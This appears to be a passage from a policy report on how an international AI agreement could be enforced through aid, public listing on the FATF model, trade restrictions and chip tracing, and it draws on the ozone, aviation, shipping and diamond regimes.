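A fund could still help the leading states by paying for tools they all need. It could develop tamper-proof monitors for data centres or build the neutral testing site that Harack and colleagues describe, and because the fund would be shared, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept aid from the other. This would remove a practical excuse for refusing inspection, though it would give the fund no leverage over either government.

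### Would help spread the danger?

Ozone grants replaced harmful technology with safer technology, and inspectors checked that Arnest had destroyed its old filling lines as well as installed new ones. Help with AI may instead spread the risky technology. Engineers who learn to test a model for dangerous abilities also learn how to bring those abilities out, and chips bought for hospitals can train other models. Nuclear aid has had this problem. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

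One argument for helping is that refusing would not keep AI out, since countries can already download capable models whose weights are public, and will do so with or without a regulator. That is a good reason to pay for regulators and incident offices, which add almost nothing to a country's ability to build advanced AI. It is a weaker reason to supply large amounts of compute, because a downloaded model does not give a country the means to train a better one.

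Donors can reduce the risk further by providing computing time in data centres they control, rather than chips or model weights, which they cannot recall. They can then watch for very large training runs and cut off access when they discover a breach. Several proposals for AI agreements offer shared access of this kind in return for restraint. Recipients may dislike depending on a supplier that could cut them off in an unrelated quarrel, so the treaty should specify who can suspend access and on what grounds.

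Securing model weights makes theft less likely, which benefits every party, but the same locks and network controls can also hide a forbidden project from foreign intelligence. Donors should therefore pay for this security only at sites that agree to inspection.

Assistance can support incident reporting in almost every country, and chip accounting and licensing in countries that lack trained staff. It cannot make a state with its own frontier developers comply with a development limit, though it could help pay for verifying compliance.

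## When to name a state publicly: the money-laundering lists

A public list costs far less than a fund and can reach states that would never ask for aid. The best-known lists come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has about 40 members and a wider network of more than 200 jurisdictions. No treaty gives FATF power over any of them, and it cannot fine governments or give orders to banks.

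### From evaluation to the lists

The FATF sets 40 standards, called recommendations. Countries must, for example, make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers. Experts from other governments check each country's laws and institutions against each recommendation, then judge the results in 11 areas, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers. A country can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In the current round, which FATF (2022) describes as a six-year cycle, countries have three years after an evaluation to fix the problems it found.

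Countries with the worst results go to a review group much sooner. Under the October 2024 text of the FATF procedures, which the members amended again in June 2026, any one of these is enough:

- failing grades on 15 or more of the 40 recommendations (an older version set the bar at 20)
- failing grades on three or more of six basic recommendations, including those on identifying customers and reporting suspicious payments
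- low or moderate results in at least nine of the 11 areas, with at least two of them low
- low results in at least six areas.

A country cannot avoid review by refusing an evaluation, because countries that stay outside the system or block publication of their reports also go to the review group. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or a state could stay off the agreement's list by turning evaluators away.

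The review then runs as follows:

1. The country normally gets a year's observation period to fix its main weaknesses. If it largely succeeds, it never appears on a list.
2. If it falls short, the reviewers draw up a plan with deadlines and ask for a high-level political commitment. Once the country agrees, the FATF names it as a jurisdiction under increased monitoring. This is the "grey list".
3. If the country refuses to commit itself or misses most of its deadlines, the FATF can move it to the "black list" of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action. Members should then tell their banks to make extra checks on business with it.
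4. If it still does not act, the FATF can call for countermeasures, which are restrictions on financial dealings with the country.

To get off either list, a state must complete its plan. At least five reviewers then visit, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and that ministers intend to keep them. The members decide at a later meeting whether to remove the state. They update both lists three times a year.

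FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the members removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco in October, and mentions no additions. That leaves 18 places on this "grey list", including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. Six places left the list during 2026 and four joined it, so a listing is usually temporary. But *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

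Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the FATF's black list. The FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two and for extra checks on Myanmar.

### How a listing reaches a bank

National law turns some listings into duties for private firms. In Britain, banks and other regulated businesses must make extra checks on customers based in black-listed countries. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 this duty has applied automatically only to black-listed countries, and no longer to grey-listed ones. Firms must still assess geographic risk themselves, so a British bank may remain wary of a grey-listed country.

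Banks have their own reasons for caution. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. A bank that earns little in a small country may find it cheaper to leave than to risk a similar penalty.

Political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that listed countries were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing to the FATF's standard, and that the effect was larger in economies more integrated into global finance. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), she describes how foreign banks cut back their lending and banks in the listed country then lobby their own government to pass the missing laws.

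Comparing listed countries with unlisted ones cannot fully isolate the effect of publicity, because listed countries have more laws left to pass and also receive a plan, deadlines and advice. The stronger response among listed countries that rely more on foreign banks is more convincing evidence, since every listed country gets a plan and deadlines.

### How much a listing costs

The largest estimate of the damage is that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. It comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Capital inflows depend on many things besides the list, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select the relevant control variables from a large set of candidates.

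The estimate is surprisingly high, since many developing countries receive less foreign capital than that in an ordinary year. The method can adjust only for measured factors. If a political crisis was already driving investors away and had also stopped the government from passing its laws, the method could attribute to the list an outflow that the crisis caused.

Other researchers find smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, and they saw little sign of an effect on trade. Kudrle (2009), in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, studied earlier lists and found no substantial and consistent effect on banking investment.

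These studies measure different things, so they do not flatly contradict one another. Together they make it likely that a listing does some harm, but how much is very uncertain. Governments may comply despite that uncertainty. Sharman argued in *The Bark Is the Bite* (2009) that damage to a country's reputation can move a government without any formal sanction, and finance ministers have to decide before anyone can measure the losses. Fear of being listed could fade, though, if several countries stayed on the list for years and visibly came to no harm.

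### Poor countries and paper reforms

A foreign bank may have to run the same checks for a small, poor country as for a large one, while earning far less profit there to pay for them. If the bank withdraws, honest importers and families who depend on money from abroad lose their accounts along with the launderers, while the government that caused the problem may be little affected.

The FATF has accepted part of this criticism. FATF (2024) announced that the new round would give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. The FATF expected this change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists. Least developed countries would not face active review unless the members agreed that they posed a significant risk.

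The procedures are stricter than the announcement. A least developed country above the $10 billion line can escape review only if members reach consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. A few doubtful members could therefore keep it in the process, although it would normally have two years of observation instead of one. The drafters of an AI list should decide openly which side needs consensus, because that side will usually lose a close case.

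Critics also complain that listing produces laws without results. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76 percent of the recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, yet nearly all had low or moderate ratings for preventing laundering in the private sector. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the whole effort affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal money. That estimate leaves out laundering that the rules deterred, which nobody can count, but the FATF's own data still show the gap between laws and results.

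A government could easily make similar reforms on paper in AI. It could pass a licensing law and open an office that never refuses a licence. Evaluators would have to look at what the office had done, such as how many models it had tested itself and whether it had ever delayed a release.

### What happens to large economies

On paper, the FATF is stricter with its members than with poor outsiders, since any member that meets the referral criteria goes straight to active review. It has grey-listed some sizeable members, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. No G7 country has been on the grey list. A 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying a company's real owners, but the country's other results kept it out of the review process.

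In 2000, the FATF put Russia on an earlier blacklist. Russia passed a money-laundering law the following year, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. It wanted foreign capital and acceptance by the richer countries, and being on the list made both harder to get.

In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the members of the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia but did not list it. They put South Africa and Nigeria on the grey list the same day, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Ukraine pressed for stronger action against Russia. Its finance ministry, quoted by the state news agency Ukrinform, pointed to Russia's arms and fuel trade with North Korea and its efforts to link its banks with Iran's.

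In October 2024 FATF's members again declined to blacklist Russia. Blacklisting would have required all 40 to agree, according to the Kyiv Independent. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report relayed by the trade publication AML Intelligence. One source, though, said the members had only postponed the question to gather more evidence. In June 2026 FATF (2026) confirmed that Russia's suspension still stood.

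Russia, a powerful state with allies among the members, was able to avoid a listing. A reasonable argument for leaving it off is that the lists measure defences against illicit finance, and Russia's last evaluation, published in 2019, was fairly good. A list also used to punish wars would lose some of its value as a technical warning. But the procedures let a member nominate a country that has badly weakened its controls or consistently fails to cooperate, so the other members could have examined Ukraine's evidence on those grounds.

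An AI agreement could reduce this problem by reversing the consensus rule. A state that met published criteria would go on the list unless every other party objected, much as World Trade Organization rulings take effect. The FATF comes close to this when it refers countries for review based on their grades, but it still needs consensus for every public statement. Powerful states may refuse to join an agreement that could list them so easily.

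Banks sometimes restrict customers from a country without waiting for the FATF to list it. In October 2026, Daily News, a Ukrainian news site, reported that European banks were increasingly blocking the accounts of customers with Russian passports after Russia appeared on a list of countries at high risk of money laundering. That list was not the FATF's, and the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes a separate EU process for identifying high-risk countries. Russia also faces heavy sanctions, so the banks' behaviour cannot show what a listing would do alone. It does show that the harm falls first on individual customers, many of whom have no influence over the Kremlin.

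### Who would play the bank's part in AI

Microsoft concluded from its case studies that it is more useful to ask which functions to borrow from existing bodies than which body to copy. The FATF function worth borrowing is its use of public grades to make private companies more cautious about dealing with poorly graded states. Several kinds of company could exercise similar caution in AI.

| Private party | What it could do | Why it might not |
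|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Check customers from a listed state more closely, or refuse them large training jobs | The biggest are American or Chinese and would be acting against their own governments |
| Chip sellers | Demand proof of how buyers will use the chips | They would lose sales, and face penalties only if they break export rules |
| Insurers | Charge more to cover data centres | The richest developers can carry the risk themselves |
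| Investors | Ask for a higher return | A developer that ignores the rules may look more profitable |

The biggest difficulty is how investors would respond to a listing. Weak money-laundering controls make a country's banks riskier to deal with, so outsiders avoid them for their own protection. But if a state breaks a limit on frontier development, its companies may end up with the best models in the world, which would give customers and investors a reason to do more business with them. Heeding a listing would then go against the interests of those customers and investors, unless the law penalised them for ignoring it.

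Publicly naming a state makes more sense when its failure creates a risk for the companies that deal with it. A cloud company has reason to avoid a country whose data centres leak model weights, and an insurer has reason to care whether a government investigates AI incidents. Banks came to fear money laundering because regulators fined them for it, so an AI agreement might likewise have to make chip sellers and cloud providers liable for careless dealings with listed states.

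The state also has to need what these companies sell. The United Arab Emirates, which spent two years on the FATF's grey list before leaving it in 2024, now hosts data centres that depend on American chips. A warning that made chip sellers hesitate would quickly get its government's attention. Even a weak effect could be enough to support a cheap obligation in such a country. If an AI list had one hundredth of the effect that Kida and Paetzold estimate, a $100 billion economy would lose $76 million. The incident office costed earlier needs $4.5 million over three years. Nobody has tried such a list, so the $76 million is a guess.

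A listing would put less pressure on the United States and China. Most of the companies in the table that matter to the United States are American. China has its own cloud providers and chip makers, and US export controls already deny it many of the best foreign chips, so a listing would take little more away. In the earlier example of a rich country under a development limit, with an even chance of detection, reputation would have to be worth 80 for compliance to be the better choice, eight times the figure assumed there. Finke assumes that concern for reputation would hold great powers to an AI limit, but the FATF's record with large economies gives little support for that.

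### The White House accord as a test of reputation alone

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord calls for "robust internal controls" against hacking and for partnerships with outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

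If one of the six companies quietly dropped its auditors, the accord's standards would not be detailed enough to settle whether that was a breach, and no enforcement mechanism would lead anyone to announce one. The FATF's members can shame a government because they first publish a grade that the government has had a chance to dispute. Without such a grade, a company's critics have only their own opinion of its conduct, which the company can deny.

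Companies should in principle be easier to shame than states, because customers can switch AI providers within days and employees can resign, while few people can change their country. But public opinion of AI companies was already poor when the six signed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week earlier found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had done too little to prevent major damage. If the companies have not lost many customers over this, further bad publicity may not drive many away either.

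Nvidia signed the accord, and its position shows how hard it would be to recruit a private enforcer. As the main seller of AI chips, it could make sales conditional on a clean audit, which would put more pressure on the other five signatories than any newspaper could. But it would be threatening some of its biggest customers, and the accord has no provision for this.

Most proposals for strengthening the accord concern what should follow an audit. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's own leaders. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replies that existing law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates answer that the punishment would come only after the damage. California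 passed a law on audit standards the same month, which may give auditors there a firmer standard to measure against.

Khanna's change would be the easiest place to start, because customers, insurers and chip sellers can't act on a verdict until it is public. A treaty body could then use the same audits to evaluate a government's licensing system.

Listing can support incident reporting, licensing and chip accounting in countries that rely on foreign chips, cloud services or capital, as long as evaluators grade results as well as laws. It cannot hold a leading AI state to a development limit, and would add little pressure on such a state to meet even the lighter obligations.

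## When to restrict trade or market access

A public list relies on banks and other private firms to avoid the listed state. Governments can also restrict trade themselves, by refusing to buy from that state or sell it what it needs. They do this to make it costly to stay outside an agreement. They also do it to punish members that break the rules, as when CITES suspends a country's wildlife trade or the World Trade Organization lets an injured member retaliate with tariffs.

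Treaty membership is public, so a measure against outsiders needs no inspectors, but a measure against a member requires someone to detect and prove a breach. In the cost test, *p* is therefore close to 1 for a state that openly refuses to join and may be far lower for one that joins and cheats. A treaty needs both kinds of measure because, as *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) points out, a country can escape trade restrictions that apply only to outsiders by joining and then ignoring its obligations.

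### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

In June 1989, five months after the Montreal Protocol took effect, it had 41 parties, according to McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*. China and India were not among them. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified it. One reason was Article 4, which restricts trade between parties and outsiders. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the parties applied it in stages:

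1. **The chemicals.** Parties stopped importing the main CFCs and halons from outsiders in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in January 1993.
2. **Products that contain them.** A list that included refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers took effect in May 1992. Parties then had a year to ban imports of these goods from outsiders.
3. **Products made with them.** Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards and freeze food, although the finished goods contained none. The parties had agreed to consider banning these goods too, but in 1993 their experts reported that the solvents used in electronics left no detectable trace. The parties dropped the idea.

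A country outside the protocol could avoid the ban by submitting data showing that it already met the protocol's controls. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when they calculated their consumption, which gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join.

South Korea is the best-known case. Its factories made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, which the third stage could have shut out of American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992, a year before the parties gave up on that stage. So a threat that proved impractical may still have helped persuade it to join. The OECD also lists other reasons for joining, including aid, access to new technology and the ten extra years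 for developing countries.

Trade pressure alone did not bring most poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol. Few apart from Mexico joined before 1990, when richer countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China and India had made clear that they would join only if they received enough money. The OECD concludes that the fund was critical in bringing in China and India, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else. It also accepts that nobody can separate the fund's effect from that of the restrictions.

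Combining the ban with the fund also made the ban easier to defend. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, explains that the fund was meant to leave developing countries no worse off for joining, while the ban penalized those that stayed out. Every party also had a say in the rules. He contrasts this with a climate bill the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. Under the bill, American officials would have judged whether China and India had strict enough emission standards, and the president could have made importers buy permits for goods from countries with weaker policies. He warns that such a one-sided decision would lack legitimacy and could easily start a trade war.

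### How many countries have to join first

A trade ban does little harm to outsiders when few countries have joined the agreement, because the outsiders can trade with one another. As more countries join, the outsiders' market shrinks. Past a tipping point, joining becomes the better choice.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show this with a simple model in which five identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. A country that cuts gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that does not cut keeps 5. Free trade with each partner is worth 3, and trade under tariffs is worth nothing.

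If trade has no connection with pollution, each country's payoff is 3 higher if it keeps polluting, whatever the others do. Now suppose the countries that cut pollution form a treaty and put tariffs on the rest, which retaliate with their own. Members still trade freely with each other, and so do outsiders.

| Other countries that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
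| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

With three others in the treaty, for example, a country that joins gets 8 from cleaner air and 9 from trade with the three members, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it gets 5 from polluting, 6 from the others' cuts and 3 from trade with the one remaining outsider, for a total of 14. Joining is better once three others have joined, and staying out is better until then. The model has two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does.

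The tipping point exists only if trade with all the other countries is worth more than the gain from polluting. Here that trade is worth 12 and the gain is 3. If trade with each partner were worth only 0.5, the total would be 2, and joining would not be worthwhile however many countries were members.

Retaliation also either raises the number of countries that must join before the rest follow or removes that tipping point altogether. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, and he assumed that the outsiders had promised not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that this promise isn't credible, because a country refrains from tariffs only when others do.

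In practice, the tariffs should wait until enough countries have ratified. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar rule on students at two German universities, playing in groups of five for small sums. In one version, a single vote was enough to link trade to the shared benefit. In the other, linking needed as many votes as the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to cooperate.

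When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried linking under each rule. Four of the 19 failed to coordinate when one vote was enough, while almost all did well under the stricter rule. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried linking when one vote was enough, and fewer than half succeeded. Under the stricter rule, only three-quarters tried, but those groups succeeded. A threshold therefore makes groups less likely to try linking but much more likely to succeed if they do. The participants were students with no rivals to fear or armies to supply, so the result is better evidence about coordination than about how great powers would behave.

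The ozone treaty itself also provides some evidence. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate how their decisions affected one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, it found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. This effect is hard to isolate because aid and alarming news about the ozone layer arrived in the same years.

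### Russia's sale of 70.2 tonnes

Barrett wrote in 2008 that the parties had never needed to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. But a ban on trade with outsiders also has to restrain members who want to sell to them.

The parties have added chemicals to the protocol through amendments, and a country that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less damaging substitute for CFCs, to a state that had ratified neither of the relevant amendments, and Russia itself reported the sale. In UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*, the parties recorded that the export put Russia in noncompliance with the ban on trade with non-parties. They decided that no further action was necessary because Russia had introduced rules to prevent a repeat, but said they would monitor its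 progress closely.

This was a sensible response to a small sale that the seller had reported. It also fits a pattern: the parties treat members more gently than outsiders. In 1997 they required every party to license its imports and exports of the chemicals, because smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. But the OECD notes that they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. Governments are more willing to penalise a few countries outside the treaty than to create a penalty they might face themselves.

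A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would have the same weak point. An outsider would need only one willing seller or one careless customs office inside the agreement to get chips, so the ban would depend on members being able to trace their chips.

### How aviation and shipping avoid a collective vote

In civil aviation, countries can punish poor safety oversight without the agreement of all members. Under the Chicago Convention, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there, and countries are obliged to accept one another's safety certificates only if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. A government therefore already has the power to bar an unsafe foreign airline.

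The process has three steps:

1. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, examine a country's aviation authority. They check its laws, its inspectors and how it licenses airlines and pilots.
2. ICAO publishes the results. If it finds a serious risk that the country has not dealt with, it announces a "significant safety concern".
3. Other governments decide what to do about flights to their own airports. The United States makes its own assessment of foreign authorities, and the European Union keeps a list of airlines it has banned.

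In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. The same month, the European Union decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

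Thailand could not rely on a few friends to block the American decision in a council, as Russia could at the FATF, so one large market was enough to put pressure on it. But because each government decides for itself, it can also be too lenient towards a friend, or use safety as an excuse to protect its own airlines. The published audit limits this abuse by giving everyone the same facts.

Shipping works similarly. The country where an owner registers a ship certifies that it meets international standards, and the International Maritime Organization audits how well countries do this. Ports rely more on their own inspectors, who can board a foreign ship and detain it until the owner fixes the faults. Regional groups of port authorities publish detention records for each country of registration, and inspectors pay more attention to ships from countries with bad records.

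MARPOL, the oil-pollution treaty, also requires ports to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than those from parties. An owner therefore gains little by registering a tanker in a country outside the treaty. As more ports insisted on the standard, tankers that failed to meet it could enter fewer ports, which created another tipping effect. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* reports that over 99 percent of shipped oil now travels to MARPOL's specifications.

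Both systems rely mainly on countries' self-interest. A country that bars an unsafe aircraft or a leaking tanker protects its own people and coast, so it has a reason to act even if no other country does.

### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

The ozone, aviation and shipping regimes are well-known successes, so they may give too favourable a picture. A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues provides a broader test. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies.

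Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance. They advise policymakers that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective. Enforcement was the only treaty design choice that showed this potential.

This supports the enforcement school, but less strongly than it first appears. A trade treaty that increases trade has done what its parties wanted, which is different from using trade to enforce a promise about something else. "Enforcement" can also be defined broadly. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol for a similar review, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. If Hoffman's team used a similar definition, their finding is not specific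 to trade measures.

The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through changes in norms and contact among governments, rather than through slower legal processes. Selection is a problem here too, since governments may accept enforcement only where they already expect to comply. Statistical studies usually need non-members for comparison, so a treaty that nearly every country has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol, is hard to evaluate. The review is a good reason to include enforcement in an AI agreement, but it doesn't show which kind to include.

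### What governments could withhold in AI

Advanced AI depends on goods and services that come from a few countries, which gives those countries unusual leverage.

| What to withhold | Who controls it | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers; factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Smuggling, stockpiles and Chinese chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Dutch, Japanese and American firms | Machines already delivered keep running |
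| Cloud services | Mainly American and Chinese companies | The target can turn to the other country's providers |
| Markets for AI services | Any country with many paying customers | Users want the best model, and can download open ones |

These measures work at different speeds. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within a day. A ban on chip sales leaves chips already delivered in use, so it slows the next training run more than the current one. Withholding chipmaking machines is slower still, but its effect may last longest, because only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. When the other parties have to respond within months, cutting off cloud access is the most useful of the four measures, provided the target depends on cloud services.

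*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that states could refuse goods whose supply chains embody AI from countries without an international certificate. But a car designed with a forbidden model looks like any other car. The ozone negotiators met the same problem with circuit boards, which carry no trace of the CFCs used to clean them. A ban on the AI service itself is more practical, because a regulator can usually identify the company that sells it.

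The aviation model fits such services fairly well. An international team could audit how a country licenses and tests its developers and publish the results. Each government would then decide whether to let that country's models into its own market. Some of the necessary law exists. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

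Barring an airline keeps its aircraft out of the country's skies, but barring an AI service does not stop the company from training a forbidden model at home that never reaches foreign customers. The importing country would also give up a useful product. It has a strong reason to do so if the model itself is unsafe, but a weaker one if the company broke a rule elsewhere.

### Who can answer in kind

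These tools could be very powerful against a small country. A country that hosts data centres but makes no chips could lose its chip supply and its foreign customers, and it would have little to withhold in return. This is convenient for the countries that impose the restrictions, but the restrictions would be less legitimate if only weak states ever faced them.

China can respond by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and factory equipment. It refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to halt production. In October it announced wider rules that would also cover certain goods made abroad with Chinese materials. The following month it suspended those rules for a year under a truce with Washington. Under the same truce, Washington suspended an extension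 of its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and neither concession depended on how anyone developed AI.

China also controls exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say in the proposed sale of TikTok's American business by its Chinese owner. China could also require licences to deploy advanced models overseas.

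That would put little direct pressure on American developers, who do not depend on Chinese models. It could matter more to other countries. A government that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on American chips might need permission from both China and the United States, and each could use its licence to discourage cooperation with the other.

Rare earths give China more leverage over the United States, but using them would hurt both sides. Barrett describes a similar problem in the Kyoto Protocol, which allowed members to suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. If the violator was a large seller, suspending it would raise prices for all buyers, giving them reason to oppose the penalty. He adds that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. Governments may doubt that either country would let its own factories sit idle to punish a breach abroad. A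 crisis could make the threat believable, but also much more dangerous.

### Trade measures between the two largest AI powers

The earlier example of a rich country under a development limit shows how easily the tipping argument can fail. That country gained 100 by breaking the limit and had 120 in trade to lose. Suppose it has ten trading partners, its trade with each is worth 12, and treaty members trade only with one another.

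Suppose a country has ten equal trading partners, trade with each is worth 12, and treaty members trade only with one another. If all ten partners have joined, the country gets 120 from trade by joining and 100 from unrestricted development by staying out, so it joins. If only nine have joined, joining is worth 108, while staying out is worth 112: 100 from development and 12 from trade with the other outsider. A single hold-out therefore changes the country's choice, and the most likely hold-out is the other AI power. Real trading partners differ in size, and a large rival outside the treaty would weaken the incentive to join more than the loss of one-tenth of the market does here.

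The United States and China would therefore both have to join before any trade measures took effect. A treaty could make this a condition, and also require ratification by the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. Either power could then block the measures by not ratifying, but a bloc led by one could not use the treaty against the other.

Export controls that governments already use against rivals make the problem worse because they leave less trade to threaten. Suppose existing controls have cost the country 50 of its 120 in trade. If it violated the agreement, it could lose only the remaining 70, plus 10 in reputational cost. That total of 80 is less than the 100 it would gain, so even certain detection would not deter it. If the other parties restored the 50 for as long as inspections went well, the potential loss would return to 130, and the country would again do better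 by complying if the chance of detection was above 0.77.

Restoring trade is hard, partly because chips sold as a reward strengthen a rival and keep working after the next dispute. A supplier could reduce that risk by selling chips in small batches, each after an inspection that finds no violations, or by renting out computing time instead. The target country may also doubt that the controls will stay lifted, so the treaty should specify which breaches would bring them back.

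A sudden cut-off is the most dangerous option. The target might see it as an attempt to keep the country permanently behind, retaliate by restricting exports of its own materials, and speed up work on domestic chips. It would then have less trade left to lose and less reason to let inspectors in. Between these two powers, a graduated response that starts by delaying the next batch of chips would be safer than a general embargo.

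Trade measures can support licensing and chip accounting in countries that depend on foreign chips, cloud services or customers, but they are too heavy a penalty for most failures to report incidents. They could help sustain a limit on AI development only if both leading powers and their main suppliers joined, and if those powers tied some of their existing export controls to compliance.

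## Tracing AI chips: lessons from diamond certification

Governments need to know where the AI chips already sold have gone before they can withhold chips from a treaty violator or detect a hidden stock. The longest-running attempt to trace a small, valuable product across borders is the Kimberley Process, which has certified rough diamonds since 2003. It grew out of a United Nations report that found the Angolan rebel group UNITA was exchanging diamonds for weapons.

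### From the mine to the export parcel

The scheme leaves nearly all the work to national governments.

1. **Controls at home.** Each participant passes laws and sets up controls to keep rebel diamonds out of its legal trade, from the mine to the point of export. Where thousands of people dig with hand tools, officials often have only a dealer's word for where a stone came from.
2. **Sealed parcels.** Before export, officials seal the stones in a tamper-resistant container. A national authority issues the certificate that has to travel with the shipment, as Israeli Diamond Industry's *The Kimberley Process* explains.
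3. **Trade among participants only.** The importing country checks the parcel and confirms its arrival to the exporter. Refusing to trade with outsiders could break world trade rules, so World Trade Organization members granted the scheme a waiver.
4. **Matching statistics.** Participants file figures for production and trade, and one country's exports should match another's imports. In 2004 the Republic of the Congo could not explain where many of the diamonds it exported had come from, and the scheme removed it until 2007.
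5. **Peer review.** Teams of officials, industry representatives and campaigners visit participants and report on their controls.
6. **Consensus.** Only governments make decisions, and any one of them can block a proposal.

A Kimberley Process certificate covers a batch of stones, not each stone, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Rules To Stop the Trade in Blood Diamonds Are Too Weak*. Trading hubs can mix stones from several countries and export them under "mixed origin" certificates that need not name the countries. The controls apply only to uncut stones. Prokerala's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the world's diamonds go to India for cutting and polishing. A Russian stone polished there may leave with Indian origin on its papers.

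The Kimberley Process covers about 99.8 percent of rough diamonds on the open market, according to New Lines Magazine. Prokerala's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant. Participants filed 54 annual reports for 2025, but the monitoring group finalised only six reports on review visits in 2026. At that rate, each participant would get a completed review about once a decade.

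### Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and Russia

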